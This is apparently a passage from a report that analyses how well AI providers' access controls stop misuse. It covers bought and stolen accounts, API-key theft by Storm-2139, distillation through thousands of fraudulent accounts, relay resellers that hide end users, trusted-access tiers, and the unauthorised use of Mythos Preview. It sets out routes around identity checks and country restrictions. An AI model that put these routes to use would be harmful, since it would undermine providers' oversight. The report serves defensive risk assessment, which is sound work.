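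Collecting the data creates a further risk, because someone whose facial data is stolen cannot change their face as they would a password. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that the facial geometry templates in Anthropic's June policy may count as biometric information under some US state laws. Sostav's *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей* reports a proposed class action in Illinois by a man who had to upload his driving licence to regain his account. He claims that Anthropic did not tell him beforehand how long it would keep his data or when it would destroy it. A court has yet to rule on his claims.

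Using Persona keeps the images off Anthropic's systems, but it also makes many companies' customers dependent on one vendor. Persona also provides age checks for ChatGPT. In early 2026 researchers found a readable copy of Persona's website code on servers authorised for US government use, and Biometric Update reports that Persona fixed the problem. The finding involved code, not passports, but it added to distrust among users of the messaging service Discord, which dropped its plans for age checks through Persona.

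Deleting the data quickly would limit the damage from a breach, but it would also make the check less useful against banned people, whom it is best placed to stop, because a provider can't recognise a banned person's face without a stored record of it. Searching stored faces also produces errors. NIST allows one false match per 1,000 searches, so a million new applicants could produce 1,000 false alarms. NIST requires a person to review such a match before a service refuses anyone because of it.

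## Accounts that are bought, shared, stolen or resold

An identity check links a person to an account at one moment. The misuse comes later, when the provider can tell only that a request arrived with a valid password or API key (a code that a customer's software sends with each request). If someone other than the verified person sent the request, the check could not have stopped them, so its PFD for that misuser is 1, even if it reliably detects forged passports.

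There are four main routes to an account that doesn't lead back to its real user:

| Route | Whom the provider's records point to | What happened at the identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk registration | Invented people, or people who lent their details | The seller got past it, if there was one |
| Sharing or sale by a genuine holder | A real person who agreed | The holder passed honestly |
| Theft of a password or key | A real customer who may not know | The customer passed before the theft |
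| Resale of a connection | The reseller's accounts | The end user never faced it |

These routes overlap because a reseller may use bought, shared or stolen accounts. An analyst who adds separate estimates for each route could count the same misuse twice.

### What a fake account costs

The best price data are for phone numbers. Most online platforms text a code to each new user, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* indexes these prices for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules.

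A phone number from Japan cost 19 times as much as one from the United States, but the higher price protects only services that require Japanese numbers, because buyers can otherwise choose a cheaper country. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post.

Paying a vendor to pass the phone check doesn't always work. The Cambridge team's attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 per cent with another. At $0.26 per attempt without refunds, a verified account would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and at most $0.29 from the second. Since buyers can switch to the better vendor, the phone check's probability of failure on demand (PFD) against them is above 0.9.

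These prices are averages across social networks, shops and other platforms, so accounts on AI services may cost more or less. They also cover only the phone check. The nearest precedent for an identity check with a selfie comes from *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian reports that iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30 to buyers who wanted them for Worldcoin, a project that uses eye scans to confirm that its users are real people. Qian also describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete identity checks, which the recruits pass with genuine papers.

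Other people share accounts they opened for themselves. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* describes resellers who pool subscriptions and divide the unused capacity among dozens of customers, though much of its information comes from an online forum.

### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using stolen API keys to generate prohibited content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The keys belonged to customers of the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and the thieves had collected them from public websites.

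Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into creators, providers and users. Creators built the tools for abusing the service, and providers adapted these tools and sold them in several price tiers. Users often made sexual images of celebrities. The group also altered what the AI services would do, so in this case the theft weakened the technical safeguards as well as hiding the users.

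Stricter identity checks on new customers would not have prevented any of this, because the keys belonged to genuine customers. They might even have made an investigation harder at first, because the records would have linked the activity to the victims' verified identities.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The lawsuit came about five months after the discovery, which is far too slow to stop someone who needs only a few days of access. Cancelling a stolen key is faster, but in its account Microsoft doesn't say how long the keys kept working.

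Microsoft claims that the action had a powerful deterrent effect, citing members' anxious discussion of the lawsuit and their blaming of one another. That suggests they took it seriously, but an analyst would need the number of attempts before and after the action to justify lowering the initiating-event frequency. The case also doesn't settle whether usage policies are enforceable by themselves, because Microsoft accused the group of breaking US law as well.

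### Twenty-four thousand fraudulent accounts

The largest published counts come from distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic prohibits competitors from distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

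Anthropic made a larger accusation in June 2026. Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, describes a letter to two US senators alleging that Alibaba's AI team had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. A programmer who relies on Claude could easily have as many, so a daily limit low enough to stop these accounts would also have restricted honest customers.

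Anthropic made these attributions itself, basing the February ones on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. MeriTalk reported that US security agencies later issued an advisory making similar accusations against six Chinese firms, including all four that Anthropic had named. The advisory supports the claim that such campaigns exist but doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts.

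Even if the counts are exact, they don't provide a PFD, because they leave out the sign-ups Anthropic refused and the accounts it missed. The Alibaba figures do show that access controls failed to keep out a large and determined organisation, because the alleged campaign came after Anthropic had tightened its checks in February and begun asking some users for identification in April.

Such an opponent can also adapt quickly. According to the February account, Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

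Anthropic recognised the distillation campaigns by their huge volume, repetitive prompts and coordination between accounts. A person who needs a hundred answers for a weapons project would not produce this pattern. Anthropic's success in finding distillation is therefore little evidence that it could find someone who bought an account from the same seller and misused it on a small scale.

### Resellers who hide the end user

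Many of the fraudulent accounts belonged to resellers. A reseller runs a relay, a server that forwards customers' requests to the provider through the reseller's own accounts. According to Anthropic, one such network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays serving users in China in eight days of scanning data, and later more than 80,000. The increase may reflect a longer search as well as a growing market. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them, so persuading one host to act would leave most of them running.

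Most of the people behind these relays may have no harmful purpose. Qian argues that US officials and Anthropic misunderstand the market by treating it as a tool of a few Chinese AI companies, because its customers include professors, students, hobbyists and ordinary programmers. In support of this, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code or text of 187 research papers.

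A relay count therefore doesn't measure the number of misuse attempts. But a relay's many ordinary customers make a harmful one harder to find. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that people can use resold access for hacking and phishing as well as distillation, and that mixed traffic makes malicious activity hard to detect. The provider's content classifiers can still scan each request, but the provider can't easily link one customer's requests if the relay spreads them over many accounts.

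Resold access is also cheap, usually 70 to 90 per cent below the official price according to Qian, so $1,000 worth of Claude usage would cost $100 to $300. Resellers can charge so little partly because they use promotional credits and share subscriptions. Some may also sell their customers' conversations, though Qian's research has not confirmed that this happens systematically.

Relays also sometimes charge less because they give the customer a different model. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked questions that the official models usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. Seven of the ten low-priced relays gave answers that differed from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The sample was small and not random,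 and the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The other 11 relays may not always have supplied the model they sold. In a simulation where a cheaper OpenAI model supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Astra's, the test detected the substitution only 4 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues had similar results with older models. Eleven of the 24 model connections they tested, from three resellers, failed an identity test.

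A misuser who pays a reseller for a frontier model may get a weaker one, which probably prevents some harm. An analyst still can't credit the provider with this, because it depends on resellers being dishonest, and the provider doesn't control them.

### Rules about countries and owners

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Until September 2025, a Chinese company could still get access through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic then excluded any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Under this rule, a Singapore firm that is 60 per cent owned by a Chinese company can't be a customer, wherever its staff work.

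These restrictions depend on different controls. A provider can automatically block connections from a particular country's network addresses, which is an engineered barrier, though some users can get around it. The ownership rule is only a contract term until somebody checks who owns the customer.

Resale weakens both restrictions. The relay can be in a permitted country, so Anthropic sees a permitted address. The ownership rule applies to whoever holds the account, and the reseller's customers don't have accounts with Anthropic. A Chinese-owned company that Anthropic would refuse as a customer can therefore use Claude without making a false statement to Anthropic.

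Some resellers reportedly set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business agreements with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* takes this claim from a Korean newspaper's report, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, checking only who owns each account holder would miss the customers who matter. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of one Beijing office building who says six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

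The ownership rule probably deters large companies that want proper contracts and have a reputation to protect. It is irrelevant to many other harm scenarios, because a lone novice in a supported country breaks neither the ownership rule nor the country restriction.

### What each countermeasure closes

No single measure covers all four routes. The table separates measures that can block someone automatically from those that rely on a promise:

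| Countermeasure | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-backed login | Using a stolen password | Willing sharing, resale, stolen API keys | Engineered barrier |
| Linking accounts by device and payment | Running many accounts together | Single accounts, and groups with no visible links | Engineered barrier if it blocks automatically |
| A limit on accounts per identity | Opening many accounts with one passport | Recruiting more people, resale from one account | Engineered barrier |
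| A duty on resellers to identify customers | Anonymous use through authorised resellers | Unauthorised resellers | Contract term |
| A ban on resale | Open resale by law-abiding firms | Everyone willing to break the contract | Contract term |

Hardware-backed login requires a physical device that holds a secret code. OpenAI now requires it for some cybersecurity users. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check connects a person to the account, while the device protects later logins. The device makes accounts much harder to steal by phishing, but it would not have stopped Storm-2139, which used API keys. Software sends these keys without anybody logging in, so they need their own protection, such as short expiry times or limits on which computers may use them. Hardware-backed login also doesn't stop account holders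 from logging in and letting somebody else use the account.

Detecting links between accounts works best against bulk registration. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and it has built tools to detect such groups. A system that finds a link and automatically refuses the next sign-up acts as a barrier, but if it only lists the accounts for staff to review, separate evidence is needed on how staff respond. Acting on every shared card or device would also affect families and small firms.

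Limiting the number of accounts per identity makes bulk registration more expensive. If the limit were one account per person, 24,000 accounts would require 24,000 people to pass the check. OpenAI already limits its verified API accounts per identity. But the limit works only where every account has to be verified, and Anthropic verifies only some accounts. The limit also does little about a relay that serves many customers from a single account.

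Duties on resellers are the only measure in the table aimed directly at identifying the end user. OpenAI already requires resellers to get its approval, and it could make customer checks a condition of that approval. It could also reject any request without a code for a verified end user. OpenAI would still depend on resellers to assign the codes honestly, so it would have to audit the resellers before claiming credit for reducing risk.

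Resellers who never asked for approval are a harder problem. Zhang and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 services they studied did not make clear who ran them, and four had closed by the time the paper came out. A provider can hardly enforce a contract against an operator it can't identify, and the closures may not matter much if customers can move to another relay.

### Why a price is not a failure probability

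The price of an account measures what an attacker pays for it, not how often a check fails. If anyone can buy a working account for $0.29, the check has a PFD close to 1 for anyone with that amount. If the price rises to $30, the PFD is still close to 1 for anyone willing to pay it.

The effect depends on how many accounts a person needs and how much they can spend. In the earlier example, a novice needed 100 harmful answers and lost each account after five, so the project took 20 accounts. The next table compares the cost of those accounts with the spending limits of $10,000 for a skilled individual and $30,000 for a novice.

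| Price per account | Cost of 20 | Share of $10,000 | Share of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 (a US phone verification) | $5.20 | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| $30 (roughly the iris-scan price) | $600 | 6% | 2% |
| $500 (invented) | $10,000 | 100% | 33% |

Many individuals have much less money than the upper limit, so $600 could deter some of them, but it would hardly deter organised criminals or a state-backed team. Even 25,000 accounts at $30 each would cost $750,000, a small expense for a company the size of Alibaba.

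To work out how much an account's price reduces risk, an analyst has to estimate what share of each attacker class would give up at that price. If a tenth of novices and no criminals gave up, the factor would be 0.9 for novices and 1 for criminals, far from the 0.1 of a tenfold reduction.

Price changes may be more informative than price levels. If a provider strengthens its identity check and its accounts then become more expensive while accounts elsewhere don't, that would be evidence from outside the company that the check had made accounts harder to obtain. But demand can also move prices. The Cambridge researchers found that prices for Telegram and WhatsApp verifications rose by 12 and 15 per cent before national elections, probably because more people wanted them.

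The cheapest route to the model also limits what any one check can achieve. Wu and colleagues chose most of their relays from those with a minimum deposit of $15 or less. Raising the price of a verified account to $500 would do little to stop a misuser who could get the same answers through one of those relays.

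## Tiered access and trusted-user programmes

AI developers can make cheap accounts less useful for misuse by keeping the riskiest capabilities off them. In a trusted-access programme, ordinary accounts stay on a default tier with full safeguards, while vetted users on higher tiers get a more capable model, fewer refusals or both.

Providers set up these programmes because their safeguards also block legitimate work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code. A programmer who wants to fix the flaws and an intruder who wants to exploit them could send the same request. A classifier given only the request must block both or allow both, so OpenAI also checks who is asking.

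### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. In April it announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place by May. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, vetted defenders had the same model with classifiers that blocked fewer requests, and a smaller group had GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused fewer requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for jobs such as penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its own systems to find weak points.

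In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders and reserves Daybreak Red for advanced work with specialised models. The newest of these models is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The table shows who could use what by late November, based on OpenAI's help page for the programme:

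| Models | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
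| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Blue approval alone therefore changes nothing on the newest general models. One of them is GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber capability in its own safety framework. OpenAI has said it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users, which would make the Blue checks matter much more.

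Approved users also have the standard safeguards by default. An administrator has to turn on reduced refusals for particular employees or projects, and people who log in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through ChatGPT must turn them on again before making a request. These steps make accidental use of reduced refusals less likely, but an approved user who intends misuse can still turn them on.

### What applicants have to show

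With a few exceptions, individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Biometric Update reports that, besides the document check, OpenAI looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI also considers the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. The organisation fills in a form about its security work, and Persona, which also checks individuals, verifies the business. OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. The organisation's administrator turns on access for employees, so OpenAI depends partly on the organisation to keep everyone else out.

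From 1 September 2026, OpenAI required individuals in Daybreak to have a hardware security key. Existing users had until 1 October, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. The key must be a certified physical device that never releases its secret code, so a passkey (a stored login code) on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Users need two secure login methods but only one has to be a physical key, so an account may be easier to steal than if the key were the only way to log in.

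OpenAI enforces the requirement automatically, at least in part. People who turn off the protection can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again. Support staff can't bypass the login for someone who has lost a key, and recovering the account with a saved code involves a 48-hour wait.

Separate login rules apply to organisations. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, where staff log in through one company-wide system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. These controls are stronger than the option OpenAI gave organisations in May, which was to attest that their login resisted phishing, because an attestation is only a promise until someone checks it.

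Keys and single sign-on cannot correct a mistake made when a user was admitted. In November, OpenAI reported on its troubleshooting page that it had fixed a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It asked the account holders to apply again, which suggests that some had got in without a valid check. OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected or how long the problem had lasted. For anyone who could have benefited from the problem, the check's probability of failure on demand (PFD) may have been close to 1.

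Organisations also accept a participant addendum, a contract included in OpenAI's application form that adds to its ordinary terms. Customers promise that their answers are true, that they will use the models only for authorised defensive work by their own staff, and that they will not share or sell access without written consent. They must report suspected unauthorised use immediately. If a customer's breach of the addendum leads to a third-party claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, without the usual limits on liability. Government bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt.

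The addendum is likely to deter more people than a usage policy does, because OpenAI knows who has signed it and a security company that broke it could lose contracts and its reputation. Like the policy, though, the addendum gets no credit as a protection layer. OpenAI acknowledges on its form that it does not expect the programme's checks to prevent all misuse.

### When a gate replaces a layer

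Suppose 100 people a year apply to a trusted-access programme to misuse it. The gate, meaning all the checks an applicant must pass, has a PFD of 0.05. Ordinary accounts have a classifier with a PFD of 0.01, and the higher tier removes it.

Without the programme: 100 × 0.01 = 1 success a year

Through the programme: 100 × 0.05 = 5 successes a year

Replacing a classifier that stopped 99 per cent of malicious users with an access check that stops 95 per cent lets five times as many succeed, or five in every 100 rather than one.

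The true total is slightly higher, because the 95 people whom the gate turned away still have ordinary accounts. The classifier fails for about one in a hundred of them, which adds 0.95. With *g* as the gate's PFD and *c* as the classifier's, the total is:

successes = malicious applicants × [g + (1 − g) × c]

In the example, that is 5.95. The total can't drop below 1 however good the gate is, because a rejected applicant is in the same position as before. A programme that removes a working safeguard therefore adds some misuse unless its gate is perfect or it deters people who would otherwise have misused an ordinary account.

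Nobody has to get past both the gate and the classifier, so the analyst should treat the two routes to the model as separate scenarios and add their results. Because the provider operates both safeguards, an analyst could easily mistake them for two layers, multiply 0.05 by 0.01 and predict 0.05 successes a year, which is about 120 times too few.

The gate does deserve credit if the alternative is to give everyone the version without the classifier. In that case, it would cut the number of people who succeed from 100 to about six. Much of the disagreement over trusted access may come from people comparing the same gate with different alternatives.

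A provider can also keep part of the safeguard in the higher tier. If a narrower classifier there still stopped four out of five malicious users, only one of the five admitted would succeed, and the total would be 1.95 instead of 5.95. OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop, mentions more monitoring and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour, but gives no failure rates for either measure.

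The 0.05 is invented and probably generous. Most misusers with genuine identity documents would pass the identity check, leaving the professional checks to stop them. Those checks might work well against a novice with no connection to security work, but they would be much less reliable against someone with a real job in the field or a criminal group with a registered security company. With a gate PFD of 0.5, the total would be 50.5 successes. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many applicants it refuses or how many approved users later misuse their access, so nobody outside the company can estimate the real figure.

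### What the higher tiers remove

OpenAI has published some evidence on the other half of the calculation, the protection that approved users leave behind. In August it tested how often its models completed advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or bypassing a login:

| Model and tier | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
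| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

According to OpenAI's announcement, Blue removed the system-level safeguards that screen security requests. Removing them made almost no difference on this test, because the model itself refused nearly everything. If the results are taken at face value, the screening stopped only a quarter of the requests that the model would otherwise have completed. Red users get a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less, so for them the access control replaces both the screening and the model's own refusals.

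These rates can stand in for the classifier's PFD in the earlier calculation. Each of the 100 malicious applicants makes one advanced request, and the gate again has a PFD of 0.05:

| Higher tier offered | Completed for the 5 admitted | Completed for the 95 refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no one admitted | no one refused | 1.5 |
| Blue | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Red | 4.8 | 1.4 | 6.2 |

By this estimate, fairly weak access controls on Blue would have little effect on the most dangerous requests, but the controls on Red matter a great deal. This supports OpenAI's decision to require separate approval for Red.

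The estimate is rough because OpenAI wrote and ran the test itself, and completing a request isn't the same as carrying out a successful attack. A real attacker would also reword a refused request and try again. Blue must make more difference to less advanced requests, or defenders would have no reason to apply for it. OpenAI's more recent help pages warn that system-level blocks can still appear after approval, so Blue may now lift fewer restrictions than it did in August.

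### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took a stricter approach with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme for using it defensively. Ordinary customers got no version of the model. Anthropic gave access to 11 named outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations. It also offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

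A closed list avoids many of the problems with identity checks. Anthropic didn't need to check identity documents to know that Apple was a real company, and a stranger with a forged registration couldn't apply. But compared with not releasing the model at all, every way of getting past the list added risk, because outsiders previously had no access.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models are closer to OpenAI's tiers. They come in pairs that share an underlying model but have different safeguards. The gate would be easier to assess for such a pair than for GPT-5.6-Cyber, because OpenAI trained that model to be better at some tasks as well as to refuse less. If both models in a pair have the same capabilities, any difference in what they will do for a misuser comes from the safeguards that the gate has to replace.

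Some large customers also ask providers not to store their conversations, which could remove another safeguard, later review of the records. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic addresses this with a system that combines this privacy with automated monitoring for misuse. Apparently for a similar reason, OpenAI generally requires Private Safety Processing when customers use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention. Approval for Daybreak doesn't by itself entitle a customer to zero retention.

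### Access to Mythos through a contractor

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The group belonged to a private Discord channel whose members looked for information about unreleased AI models. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration. According to The Next Web, an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appeared to have been involved.

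Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Bloomberg found that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the launch.

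In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether it had used the model's offensive capabilities. Anthropic does not seem to have published the results of its investigation since then, so accounts of the cause rely on press reports.

Access control in the contractor's environment failed to limit the model to authorised people. Anthropic never vetted the group, because it never applied to be a Glasswing partner. The vetting therefore had a PFD of 1 for these users, no matter how carefully Anthropic had chosen its partners. Stolen API keys bypass an identity check in the same way.

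The group apparently did no harm, but this is not evidence that a safeguard worked. People with worse intentions would have had the same two weeks, enough time to look for flaws in a lot of software. It is also unclear whether Anthropic discovered the access before Bloomberg asked about it. A single known incident is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He may be right. If each person with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent, with 100 people and 95 per cent with 3,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the risk also grows with the number of people for other small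 figures. Approving an organisation therefore means trusting everyone who can reach the model through it, including contractors.

### Proposals for biology

Trusted access is less developed for biology than for cybersecurity, at least in public. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, found little guidance on giving verified researchers controlled access, and most of the policies they considered assumed that information was either public or private. Their own proposal sorts biological questions into three sets, with 542 expert-written test prompts:

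| Set | Prompts | General users | Verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Refuse | Answer |
| Related biology | 144 | Answer | Answer |

Under this scheme, a misuser who got past the researcher check would reach the dual-use material but not the most dangerous set, so the gate would replace a layer only where the possible harm is smaller. Marshall and colleagues allow an exception, after further vetting, for biosecurity specialists who need to test what a model can still do. A provider could run the prompts on both of its tiers to measure what its gate replaces, much as OpenAI did for cybersecurity.

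The benefit of tiered access depends partly on other providers. Marshall and colleagues warn that people can combine answers from models with different gaps in their safeguards. If one company vets applicants to its researcher tier carelessly, strict vetting at other companies may only send misusers there.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of access to the data used to train biological models. Most data would stay open. Qualified researchers could work with the most sensitive data inside a trusted research environment, a secured computer system where they run their own code. They could take results out only after a risk check.

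In such an environment, the identity check comes before other barriers instead of replacing them. If the same five malicious applicants got in each year and the check on results failed one time in ten, there would be 0.5 successes a year on average, assuming the two failures were independent. Health researchers already use such environments, though not for training large AI models.

This design is harder to apply to a chatbot. A researcher studying patient records usually wants a statistic, which can safely leave the environment while the records stay inside. Someone who asks a model how to carry out a sensitive procedure wants the sensitive information itself, so a provider can't withhold the dangerous part without making the tier useless for that request. The provider can still limit the number of requests and watch for unusual patterns, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend for data.

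### Who benefits and who is left out

The best argument for trusted access is that restricting everyone also causes harm. Many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), while the flaws they wanted to find remained open to attackers. Mozilla reported that it had used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Releasing such a model to everyone would have helped more defenders, but it would also have helped anyone who wanted to attack Firefox before the fixes were ready.

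These benefits should be counted separately from the gate's effect on misuse. Fixing a flaw makes an attack on that software less likely to succeed, whichever model the attacker uses, but it doesn't make the gate better at stopping misusers. Some of the results that providers cite also don't depend on outside access. For example, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two linked flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, which it could have done without giving any customers access.

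Critics object that the programmes favour large institutions. Glasswing's named partners were mostly very large companies. Daybreak Red is closed to nearly all individuals, and Daybreak isn't available in every country. Some researchers feel Blue's limits leave them worse equipped than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA.

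The security case for preferring institutions is mixed. A large company is easier to verify and has more to lose if it breaks the addendum. But its approval may cover thousands of employees and contractors, while an independent researcher's covers one person with a hardware key. A provider that admitted more individuals would have more applications to judge, but it might not give access to more people than if it admitted one more large company.

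Approved users can still share or resell access. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak customers from using the models for their own clients, and limiting GPT-6 Cyber to approved network addresses makes a shared API key harder to use elsewhere. However, Axios reports that OpenAI lets companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into security products and services. OpenAI has vetted those companies, but their clients may never have gone through OpenAI's checks. Protection against misuse by those clients then depends on what the product allows and whom the partner accepts.

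An employee of an approved company who turns malicious already has access, as does an honest applicant who decides to misuse it a year later. Stronger logins don't stop either of them, so a provider needs other safeguards that still apply to approved users, such as the narrower classifier in the earlier example.

Intent is the hardest thing to check, because an applicant can describe a harmful project as defensive research. It is easier to check whether a customer has authority over a particular computer system. OpenAI requires customers to have this authority, but its published requirements rely largely on their own statements. It has also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, which should reduce accidental attacks on other systems, but a malicious customer could include the victim's system in that scope. To prevent this, a provider could block attacks on any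 live system until the customer proves that they control it or provides permission that the owner has confirmed. This check would work equally well against outsiders who use false identity documents and employees who misuse their genuine credentials.

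## Account termination after misuse is detected

A provider can still terminate the account of a misuser who passed every check at sign-up. Unlike the other access measures, termination responds to what a person has done with the model, so the provider doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions in advance. But the misuse has already begun by then, and the provider has to act in time to prevent harm.

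### From a flag to a closed account

At Anthropic, the process starts with a signal from the company's own detection systems or from a user report. Many automated flags come from classifiers that scan requests and answers.

The response to a flagged account varies. When OpenAI's system flagged the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, employees reviewed it before the company closed it. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues automates more of the process. It temporarily suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, then warns and finally bans them if the requests continue. A person reviews the record only if it looks serious enough to report to the authorities.

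Anthropic warns API customers based on the amount of violating activity across the whole account, so it assesses all of a company's users together. It lists repeated violations of its usage policy as grounds for a ban, which suggests that one violation is often not enough.

Providers need human review because serious misuse is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's 10 million users are planning serious harm, and that the software flags 99 per cent of them but only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These figures are invented and overstate the software's accuracy. It would flag 990 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about ten out of eleven flags would be wrong. Banning every flagged user would be quick but very unfair, while having staff review 11,000 accounts takes time.

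A temporary suspension avoids part of this problem. If software suspends the account as soon as it raises a flag, the user can't continue during the review, so the reviewer's delay no longer counts towards the response time. But about 10,000 harmless people lose access until somebody reviews their case.

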